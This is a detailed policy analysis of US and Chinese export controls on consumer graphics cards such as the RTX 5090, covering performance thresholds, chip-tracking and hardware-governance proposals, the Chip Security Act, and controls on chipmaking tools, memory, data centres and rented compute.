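A limit of 4,000 would affect few buyers outside China, because Nvidia made the 5090 D models for the Chinese market. Nvidia could then release another version just below the limit. A limit of 1,600 would match the lowest threshold for data-centre chips and cover the ordinary gaming cards that BIS exempted in 2023.

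The notice procedure would be unworkable for ordinary retail sales because each notice can cover only one end user. If 1% of the separate graphics cards shipped worldwide in a year, or about 480,000, went to individual buyers in China and needed a notice, BIS would receive about 1,900 notices every working day. In practice, the rule would work as a ban, because exporters would stop selling these cards in China.

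The argument for raising the limit is the same one American computer companies made in the 1990s, that consumer chips improve every year while the limit stays the same. A limit of 7,000 would no longer cover the RTX 5090, and a Chinese company could then order tens of thousands of them without notice, enough for a training run on the scale of GPT-4. Those sales would also be exempt from the conditions the government attaches to H200 licences.

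### What Nvidia can do by contract

Nvidia can restrict its customers without a new law. IAPS noted that the licence for Nvidia's driver software already forbids using its gaming cards in data centres. IAPS suggested that GPU makers also void the warranties of gaming cards they suspect customers in China have put in data centres, and publicly refuse to give those customers updates or technical help.

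These terms restrain few of the buyers who matter. Breaking the driver licence is a breach of contract, so Nvidia would have to find the data centre, prove what was inside and probably sue in a Chinese court. Nvidia would also struggle to show that it had lost a sale if export controls prevented it from selling that customer a data-centre GPU. Workshops that move the GPU to a new circuit board have already given up any realistic warranty claim. Refusing support would be more of a nuisance, but anyone can download Nvidia's drivers, and an operator can keep using an old version.

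Nvidia has more power over distributors, which depend on it for future stock. IAPS proposed that BIS grant exceptions only to exporters that commit to checking their customers properly, which is practical because a handful of American companies dominate the market. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) describes a report that Nvidia had cut its list of approved buyers after pressure from Washington, having sent inspectors and phoned customers to see whether their businesses were genuine. Although that effort concerned AI chips, Nvidia could apply the same checks to distributors that order gaming cards in bulk, but not to the people who later buy the cards from a shop.

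Nvidia has had a commercial reason to keep its gaming cards worse at AI, and that has helped so far. But IAPS warned that this incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only products Nvidia could sell to AI customers in China.

### A worldwide licence: the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, that required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country. Exporters would have had to comply from 15 May. BIS wanted to stop anyone from assembling large groups of chips in places where Chinese companies might use them or smugglers might divert them.

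BIS set different rules for three groups of countries. Companies based in 18 allied and partner countries could generally receive chips without a licence if they agreed to certain conditions. Most other countries had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to about 50,000 high-end AI GPUs. China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained under the existing restrictions.

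Under the rule, consumer chips with a TPP below 4,800 stayed exempt. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 came under the worldwide licence requirement, but BIS extended licence exception ACA, which exporters can use without notifying the agency, to nearly every country outside the embargoed group. A wholesaler in France or Brazil could therefore have kept importing RTX 5090s without a licence, as long as neither it nor its parent company had its headquarters in an embargoed country.

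Nvidia nevertheless argued that the rule would affect the consumer market. Finkle, the company's vice-president for government affairs, objected in *NVIDIA Statement on the Biden Administration’s Misguided ‘AI Diffusion’ Rule* that it would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware". An unnamed source at Nvidia said in The National's *Nvidia says new Biden AI rules undermine US interests* (2025) that the rule would cover many gaming GPUs.

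The objection has some basis, because the top gaming cards fell under the new requirement and their sale would have depended on an exception that BIS could later narrow. But the immediate effect would have been smaller than the objection implies, because most gaming cards were exempt and the exception covered the rest in nearly all the newly affected countries. The rule threatened Nvidia's sales of data-centre GPUs far more.

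The rule also set a limit on quantity, regardless of chip type. A buyer outside the embargoed group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of controlled chips a year without a licence, equal to about 1,700 H100s or 4,000 RTX 5090s. A limit like this restricts large AI projects without affecting people who buy one card. But the exporter had to ship directly to the final owner, who had to certify the total received from all suppliers. The exception therefore did not cover sales through distributors, which handle most gaming cards.

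The Trump administration abandoned the rule before anyone had to comply. On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that the requirements would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule but did not repeal it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect and that the announcement itself counted as a rule that BIS had to submit to Congress.

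BIS finally repealed it on 19 November 2026 and adopted narrower controls. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send chips to a data centre in any country if it provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country. That is the combined score of about 760 H100s or 1,800 RTX 5090s. They also need a licence to sell chips to the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, though sales there to American-owned companies can be exempt.

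Malaysia and Singapore were the declared destinations in the Lui smuggling case. A seller shipping AI servers to most companies there must now apply for a licence, which lets BIS check the buyer first. The RTX 5090 is also in entry 3A090, so a shop in Singapore can still import it freely only if an exception for consumer chips covers the new requirement.

### What a lower limit would cost

Nvidia does not publish its gaming sales by country, so any estimate of the loss is rough. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, gaming brought in about $11.4 billion, or 9% of the company's revenue. China and Hong Kong accounted for about 13% of its total revenue. If their share of gaming was the same, Nvidia sold them about $1.5 billion of gaming products that year. A ban on cards above a TPP of 2,400 would cost Nvidia only part of that, because cheaper cards would remain legal and some buyers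 would switch to them.

Data-centre sales are worth far more than gaming sales. Asia Times cites analysts who valued potential Chinese sales of the H200 alone at over $14 billion a year. Nvidia could therefore bear the loss of some Chinese gaming sales. According to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*, Nvidia worries more that Chinese AI companies will stop using American technology altogether. Students and small developers can learn Nvidia's software on gaming cards, and the sales figures don't include the value of this to Nvidia.

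Chinese gamers would lose performance or pay more. Asia Times reports that the RTX 5090 is 30 to 68% faster than the RTX 5080. In *Second best not good enough, says China*, Peddie mentions illegal sales of the full RTX 5090 at 91,999 yuan, more than five times the launch price of the RTX 5090 D V2. (He converts this to $578, but it is roughly $13,000.) That price may not be typical, and export controls explain only part of it. In Germany, where US rules don't stop gamers from buying the card, Hardwareluxx found that the lowest price for an RTX 5090 had risen from about €2,100 to almost €6,000. It blamed the memory shortage and demand from AI users.

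Chinese GPU makers such as Lisuan, Moore Threads and Biren could gain customers, but reports differ on how good their products are. Asia Times describes Lisuan's LX 7G100 as equivalent to Nvidia's older RTX 4080, but the same article claims that the RTX 5080 is several times faster than the best Chinese card. These claims can't both be right, because the RTX 5080 is only moderately faster than the RTX 4080. If the LX 7G100 does match the RTX 4080, a TPP limit of 2,400 could make a Chinese card the fastest one that gamers in China could legally import or buy new. But many of them would prefer a slower Nvidia card or a smuggled one if the best Chinese card is several times slower than the RTX 5080. Peddie also judges that Chinese products trail Nvidia's in calculation speed, memory bandwidth and software.

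### China's own ban on a gaming card

In May 2026 the Chinese government reportedly restricted the RTX 5090 D V2, a gaming card that American rules allowed. According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times had seen a document showing that customs had added the card to a list of banned goods, and two unnamed people dated the decision to 15 May. President Trump was visiting Beijing that week with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Peddie describes a similar account from HKEPC, a Hong Kong hardware site, in which customs told card makers and logistics companies that it would not approve imports, but gave no reason and did not warn Nvidia.

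At least one card maker, the Chinese company Colorful, denied in June that the authorities had made any such decision and said it was still making and selling the card (Mujtaba, 2026, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*). But Colorful had a product to promote, and it may have been using chips imported earlier. The Financial Times and HKEPC appear to have had separate sources, so customs probably did block some imports, but the ban may have been narrower than the headlines suggested.

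One explanation is that Beijing wanted AI developers to buy Chinese chips. It had already discouraged companies from buying the H20 and H200, and The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports* reports that AI buyers were using the gaming card because they could not get H200s. Peddie doubts this explanation because Nvidia had limited the card's AI performance. But the card has about 71% of the RTX 5090's advertised AI speed and enough memory for many useful models, so it could compete with Chinese chips for smaller jobs.

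Card makers suggested to HKEPC that the government disliked seeing a deliberately weakened product sold to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware suggests instead that the timing was a signal to Washington that China did not need such products. Asia Times quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying that chip export controls were not a major topic at the summit. His statement gives little support to the idea that it was a bargaining move, but does not rule it out.

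Customs left the RTX 5080 alone, so the main aim was probably not to help Chinese makers of gaming cards, because the RTX 5080 is a bigger obstacle to them than a more expensive model. The other explanations fit better, since the RTX 5080 has only 16 gigabytes of memory, which makes it less useful for AI, and Nvidia sells the same version worldwide.

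## Could the chips enforce the rules themselves?

Chips could be designed to report their location or run only with permission, but existing tools cover only data-centre hardware. Nvidia has software that checks the location of its data-centre GPUs, and in November 2026 it made the software compulsory for some foreign customers. Stronger designs, such as chips that shut down when a government licence expires, are still proposals. They would work poorly on gaming cards, because an owner may keep a card offline, resell it or try to remove the restriction. Nvidia limited what buyers could do with its gaming cards in 2021, and users fully overcame the limit within about 15 months.

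### Checking where a chip is

A location check starts with a server in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The signature identifies the chip. The delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond:

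maximum distance in km = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. That rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. But a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is in China, since a congested connection also delays replies. If a chip on a home connection takes 30 milliseconds to reply, the limit is 4,500 kilometres, roughly the distance from Singapore to Beijing.

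More servers would narrow the range. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software partly works this way. A data centre's operator installs a program on each server that sends Nvidia readings such as temperature, power use and errors. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia combines these readings with communication delays to judge whether the GPUs are where they should be. On some chips, the software also checks a signed report that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. According to Nvidia, this check covers its two newest generations but not the one before, which includes the H100 and H200 that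 appear in several smuggling cases. TechRound, citing Reuters, reports that the older chips have weaker features for such checks and that Nvidia was looking at options for them.

The software was optional at first, which limited its value against smugglers, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery, but has not announced penalties for customers who refuse. For comparison, Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI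 Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025.

Location checks work best when an operator has to keep the chips switched on and reporting. If 500 GPUs in a Malaysian data centre stop replying, Nvidia can ask why and send an inspector. A gaming card stops replying whenever its owner turns off the PC, and it may then go unused for years. Officials would get millions of false alarms if they treated every missed reply as a warning sign, but if they ignored missed replies, they would miss every smuggled card that its new owner kept offline.

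### Licences that expire

Some designs would require a chip's owner to keep renewing a licence to use it. The chip would start with an allowance of computation, and a counter would reduce it as the chip worked. Before the allowance ran out, the owner would have to obtain a new licence, a short message signed by the regulator. Circuits in the chip would check the signature and refill the allowance. Ansari describes a version in which a chip without a valid licence would fall to 1% of its normal speed.

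Intel already sells server processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so some of the technology is already on the market. The extra circuits can also take up little room. One design uses 10,000 separate checking circuits of about 40,000 transistors each, which is 0.5% of the transistors in an H100 and a slightly smaller share in an RTX 5090.

The harder problem with gaming cards is deciding which ones to deny a licence. Servers could renew licences for millions of cards automatically, but if they renewed every licence, smuggled cards would get them too. To identify those, the regulator would need a record of every sale and resale, which no country keeps, or location checks that work over home connections. Mistakes would also affect ordinary buyers. Makers ship 48 million cards a year, so if the system wrongly disabled one in a thousand, about 48,000 would stop working.

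Consumers do accept a similar lock on phones. If someone steals an iPhone, they normally can't set it up again without the owner's Apple password. But the owner chooses that lock and benefits from it, because it makes the phone less attractive to thieves. An export licence would not benefit a gamer, and it would add the risk that the card stops working.

### Limits on joining chips together

Another proposal would stop buyers from combining many chips into one large computer. Each chip would exchange data at full speed with a fixed group of approved chips and slowly with all others. Ansari describes a limit, first suggested in a BIS request for comment, of less than 1 gigabyte a second outside the group. No maker sells chips with such a limit.

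The limit would be awkward for a gaming card because it has no separate link to other GPUs. Their data arrives through the same expansion slot as game data. Filling the RTX 5090's memory takes half a second at the slot's full speed of 64 gigabytes a second, but would take 32 seconds at 1 gigabyte a second. To avoid slowing games, the card would have to distinguish game data from another GPU's data, even though both can reach it through the PC's main processor.

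Developers have also learned to train models over much slower links. The Pluralis-8B run, which used mostly gaming and workstation cards, required a connection of only 200 megabits a second, a fortieth of the proposed limit.

### Hardware that applies rules locally

The most ambitious design is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A second, trusted processor would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure, and all instructions and data would pass through it. It could count calculations, keep signed records of what the chip did and block work that broke a rule, without contacting a server each time. If someone opened the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

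Ansari found no working prototype. The survey cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that meter their own use, and another four years to get enough of them into service. If the companies started at the end of 2026, enough chips would be in service between 2032 and 2034.

This hardware could apply its rules offline, which would avoid one of the main problems with location checks. But the owner of a gaming card has unlimited time to tamper with it in private. Ansari argues that hardware held by a hostile state doesn't have to be impossible to break into, as long as a break-in leaves traces that inspectors can find. Inspectors could examine a sample of GPUs in a data centre, but not in millions of homes.

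Cost is another obstacle. If the enclosure and second processor added $500 to each chip, that would be about 1.4% of the price of an H100 in the Lui smuggling case, but 25% of the RTX 5090's launch price and more than the full price of many cheaper cards.

The ratings in this table come from Ansari's four-step scale, which runs from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative".

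| Design | Ansari's rating | What exists | Main difficulty in a consumer device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Near-term in software | Nvidia's software for data-centre GPUs | Cards are often offline |
| Expiring licences | Requires R&D | Paid unlocking of features on Intel server chips | The issuer can't tell which cards to refuse |
| Limits on clusters | Speculative on the chip itself | Proposals | Games use the same connection |
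| Trusted processor in a sealed enclosure | Requires R&D | Proposals | Cost, and no inspections |

Ansari based the ratings on published work, not on hardware tests. The methods rated deployable now, such as site inspections, cloud companies' billing records and export controls, mostly depend on people and paperwork.

None of the designs would do much to control devices already in use. Nvidia could send location software to existing gaming cards in a driver update, but owners can decline an update, and software cannot add missing security circuits. A restricted new card would also compete with a very large stock of unrestricted old ones.

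### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The closest real test of a restriction on gaming cards was aimed at cryptocurrency mining rather than exports. In early 2021 gamers struggled to find graphics cards, partly because other people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid GPU owners to repeat a particular calculation many times. Nvidia designed its RTX 3060, which went on sale that February, to detect the calculation and run it at about half speed. Games ran normally, and Nvidia offered miners a separate line of products. In May it extended the limit to new versions of several faster cards.

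The first version of Nvidia's mining limit lasted less than a month on some cards, because Nvidia accidentally released software that lifted it. The later version lasted longer, but miners had recovered about 70% of the cards' normal mining speed by August 2021 and all of it by May 2022. Ethereum stopped paying for GPU calculations that September, which removed the reason for the limit, and Nvidia left it out of its next generation of cards.

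For about a year, the limit did reduce what miners could earn from the affected cards. A similar delay could help an export control agency, since AI hardware becomes outdated quickly. Engineers could also build a stronger restriction by designing it into the chip from the start.

But Nvidia had an easier task than an export control agency would, because it only had to recognise one type of calculation that no game needed. Games now use the same matrix circuits as AI models, and many people lawfully run AI on gaming cards. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. However, it did so in data centres whose operators cooperated, and it relied on signs that a single card doesn't produce, such as network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work.

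### The case for exempting consumer GPUs

Aarne and Petrie, who favour hardware-enabled guarantees, think an international agreement could probably leave out consumer GPUs. They expect governments and large companies to avoid using them in bulk, because inspectors and intelligence agencies would soon notice. They also doubt there are enough consumer GPUs for a stockpile to matter, and argue that anyone buying a large share of them would be conspicuous. Criminals could still run or fine-tune models on a few cards, but would be unlikely to have the most powerful models if developers kept those on protected chips.

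The exemption depends on governments making reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness in large clusters and to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. One low-cost option would be a small tax that favoured devices with restricted software, such as games consoles.

The claim about numbers is doubtful because matching a leading 2025 training run would take about half a million RTX 5090s, only about 1% of the graphics cards that makers ship in a year. Most cards are slower, but there are enough fast ones for a large stockpile. A better safeguard is that the purchases and the power supply would be hard to hide.

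Aarne and Petrie expect large users to hold back, but this depends on an agreement with inspections. Export controls involve no promise from China, and American inspectors have little access there. Aarne and Petrie's evidence is that major companies do not use consumer GPUs even though these offer more performance for the money. Chinese developers who can't get data-centre chips have a stronger reason to use consumer GPUs, and some reportedly trained models on the RTX 5090 D V2. However, the price advantage has largely disappeared since the paper came out in April 2025, which strengthens the case for an exemption.

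The argument's weakest assumption is that criminals couldn't get powerful models. The best open models, which anyone can download, are only a few months behind the leading closed ones. They are often too large for one gaming card, but a dozen RTX 5090s have enough memory for DeepSeek R1 compressed to about 4 bits per parameter.

Aarne and Petrie reply that controls on new consumer chips would still achieve little, because governments could not practically recall the old ones. Their argument is convincing for the next few years, but it will weaken as the old cards wear out or become too slow for new models.

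### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has also moved towards leaving gaming cards out. The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill to make exported AI chips traceable, originally covered any chip in entry 3A090, which would have included the RTX 5090 but not cards below the consumer limit, such as the RTX 5080. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

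In June the bill's main sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered another version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the annual defence bill. It excludes chips and products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". Under that wording, no gaming card, console or phone would need a tracking mechanism, however fast it was.

For data-centre chips, Huizenga's text gives the Commerce Department a year to issue a final rule. Exporters would then need a way to detect whether someone had diverted the chips. The options include regular inspections, confirmation from a trusted company that it still has the chips, and using signals to check their location. The rule would not apply to chips inside the United States, so even without the exclusion it would not cover a gaming card until someone exported it.

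The text also states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or a location check that needs new hardware. However, this wording doesn't forbid either one.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would give BIS enough extra work for ten employees and cost $12 million through 2031. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) criticises that version because its "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the June text has the same wording.

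By November 2026 the Senate's defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December negotiators got the approval of the last senator they needed to put the Act in the final bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Eastland's sources said the text had changed little, but negotiators had not yet released it. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, so the exclusion for gaming cards was not yet law.

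### Privacy, back doors and trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Two weeks later, Nvidia decided to require tracking at foreign neoclouds, which makes Foster's account more believable, at least for data-centre chips.

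Privacy matters more for a card in a home than for one in a data centre, because the home card's location is usually its owner's too. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Act, argues that signal-based location checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. The timing measurement places a chip only within hundreds or thousands of kilometres, and a visitor's internet address often reveals more to a website. But to act on the result, officials would also need to know who owned each card, and a register of owners would be much more intrusive. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* reports that Nvidia has described its own location feature as a tool for companies' fleets and not for tracking consumers.

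A kill switch raises a security problem that a location check does not. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained back doors, hidden features that let outsiders access or control a device. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. Its chief security officer argued soon afterwards that hackers could use a built-in kill switch if they found a way in. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found security flaws. When Nvidia introduced its location software later that year, it again said, "There is no kill switch," according to Vietnam Star.

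Supporters of tracking can answer the objection about kill switches by pointing out that a chip can report its location without giving anyone the power to disable the chip. But a suspicious government still has to trust the company's description of its chip. Aarne and Petrie consider such suspicion reasonable and mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival countries review an openly published design together, or send all data through two security processors, one made by each side. Governments might pay for the two processors in an agreement about data centres, but they would be an expensive addition to a gaming card.

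Foreign buyers might also turn to other suppliers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons. Foreign companies responded by building satellites without American parts, and he expects new rules on chips to have similar results. CAIS Action Fund predicts instead that officials will approve more exports if they can trace chips. Neither offers evidence of how chip buyers would react to tracking. Gamers in China may not get to choose, because customs has reportedly already blocked one Nvidia gaming card, and a tracking feature would give officials a reason to block others.

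## Could governments control something scarcer than consumer chips?

Governments can restrict chipmaking machines, the fastest memory, large data centres and rented computing power without restricting graphics cards. All four are easier to police than consumer chips because few companies supply them or they are hard to hide. Such controls can limit how large a model a country trains and how many people can use it at once. They may also delay the release of a model worth downloading, but they can't stop someone from running a downloaded model on a gaming card.

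### Chipmaking machines

Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. Each machine costs around $200 million and needs regular service from ASML's engineers. Officials therefore have one seller and a handful of buyers to watch. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one of the machines to China.

Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips with older machines, so the US government has restricted many of those too. The restrictions began in October 2022, and BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) tightened them a year later. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) then applied American law to more equipment made abroad. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aims as delaying China's development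 of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.

ASML still expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, Eastland reports. The Match Act, which congressional negotiators cleared for the annual defence bill in December 2026, would have American officials first negotiate with allies and then impose controls on foreign companies directly. An earlier draft would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. The current draft would allow servicing with American permission. This weakens the bill considerably, because complex machines soon become unreliable without maintenance.

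Even a complete ban on these machines would not reduce the supply of gaming cards, because Chinese buyers import them from factories outside China. A ban could also increase demand for the cards. IAPS thought a Chinese stockpile of gaming GPUs was most likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly succeeded, because Chinese companies would then have fewer AI chips of their own.

A Chinese designer can also get around the ban on chipmaking machines by ordering chips from a foreign factory, as Huawei did with TSMC. Factories already had to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip. According to Morrison Foerster, a November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer or its parent company is based in certain countries.

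### Advanced memory

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory, which most data-centre AI chips use. BIS added it to the control list in December 2024, as entry 3A090.c. The test divides a stack's speed by its area:

memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

The entry covers high-bandwidth memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A typical recent stack moves about 819 gigabytes a second and measures roughly 110 square millimetres, so its density is about 7. The entry doesn't cover the ordinary graphics memory on an RTX 5090, which is a different type and has a density of only about 0.7 per chip. Officials can therefore restrict high-bandwidth memory without having to decide how Nvidia markets a gaming card.

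The control makes it harder for Huawei and other Chinese companies to build fast AI chips, but it would not reduce what gaming cards can do. Those companies could use graphics memory instead, as Nvidia does in its L40S data-centre GPU, but the L40S reads data at about a quarter of the H100's speed. China can also receive the restricted memory inside finished chips such as the H20, because BIS judges those by the limits for the whole chip.

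### Large data centres

A data centre for training leading models needs a site, a large power connection and cooling equipment. Ansari describes two ways to find one. Electricity companies already measure how much each building uses, and a government can use that figure to roughly estimate the computing inside. Infrared cameras on aircraft or satellites can detect heat from undeclared buildings.

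Neither method shows what the computers are doing. Climate simulations and financial modelling can draw power in much the same way as AI training, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would mislead inspectors. Small projects are also hard to notice. According to Ansari, BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that researchers trained in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, about as much as 125 American homes use. About 260 RTX 5090s running at full power would draw the same amount.

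A government can require reports from data centres on its own territory, but it can only observe those in a rival country. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two figures could expose some smuggling. If a company had imported 10,000 GPUs but used only enough electricity for 6,000, officials would have a reason to visit. This method would not work for a gaming card in a private home, where it uses about as much power as a small heater.

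### Rented compute

A Chinese company can use Nvidia GPUs without owning them by renting time on them in another country, sending its program and data over the internet, and downloading the trained model. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as the US tightened its controls on China. The article attributes this partly to the rental trade and probably partly to smuggling.

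For almost twenty years BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote use and punish violations. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It was still not law in early December, when The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* described it as one of several pending chip proposals.

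Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, has its own provisions on remote access, and negotiators did clear that one for the defence bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them, while Eastland describes a ban on sales for at least 18 months. They may have been describing different drafts.

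BIS acted before Congress did. Its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence if an exporter knows that a foreign data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing. BIS considers each application on its merits. Data centres are exempt if they use the chips only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social media companies do, and the exporter reports the arrangement.

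About 760 H100s would reach this threshold. Running at 30% of their maximum 16-bit speed, they could do about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. That is a tenth of the estimate for training GPT-4 and about 1/150 of the amount used to train a leading model of 2025. A Chinese company could still use that many chips to fine-tune models or run them for customers.

The rule also covers chips that left the United States years ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre begins serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator must get permission. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may lose access to future exports. That threat gives BIS more power over a foreign data centre than over a trader with a few boxes of graphics cards, because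 the data centre will want new Nvidia chips every year or two.

Exporters have to do much of the checking. If a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia has responded by warning customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, as Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. Before the rule came out, Nvidia was already requiring overseas partners to reserve 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

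The 51% figure probably reflects an older rule. According to WilmerHale, BIS now says a licence was already required when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. BIS bases this on an October 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" based in China. Many companies had thought the ban covered purchases but not rentals.

This reading could be challenged in court. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the November rule, and notes that BIS had campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. BIS also credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule when it announced it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over the rule.

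A customer could also split its work among several providers. The rule adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres that operate as a unified whole, but a provider may not know that its customer has rented elsewhere. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total nears a legal threshold. This would detect a customer who splits its work only if the companies shared their records.

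Consumer chips leave a smaller gap. The rule covers the RTX 5090 but not the RTX 5080, so a data centre in Malaysia could apparently rent any number of RTX 5080s to Chinese companies. Nvidia's driver licence forbids this, and having only 16 gigabytes of memory per card would make large training runs very awkward. But the cards could be useful to a company that wanted to run thousands of copies of a small model.

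### A limit on the size of a cluster

An international agreement could restrict computing power in every country that signed it, including China. One approach would let people own chips freely until they connected enough of them to train a powerful model. The United States tried a domestic version in 2023, when President Biden ordered companies to report very large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

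The table compares the size of three thresholds, assuming that the 2023 order counted 16-bit operations.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | H100s | RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting order, 2023 | 10²⁰ operations a second, with fast networking | 101,000 | 240,000 |
| US rule on remote access, 2026 | 12 million TPP | 760 | 1,800 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, 2025 | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 38 |

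The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, wants governments to stop companies from building AI that greatly surpasses humans. Its draft would require any cluster above a threshold of computing power to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. A gaming PC with one RTX 5090 has less than a thirtieth of that computing power, so ordinary owners would have nothing to report. Chips that work together over a network would count as one cluster, so the rule would in principle cover volunteers who train a model over the internet. The draft would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

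Inspectors would struggle to find a secret cluster of this size. Sixteen H100s in two servers draw about 20 kilowatts, too little to stand out on a factory's electricity meter or show up in a satellite image. The draft therefore also relies on intelligence, inspections at suspicious sites and protection for whistleblowers.

But a cluster that small could not do much training. At 30% of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need almost seven years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. To train faster, a violator would have to hide more chips or connect several sites, and either would increase the risk of discovery.

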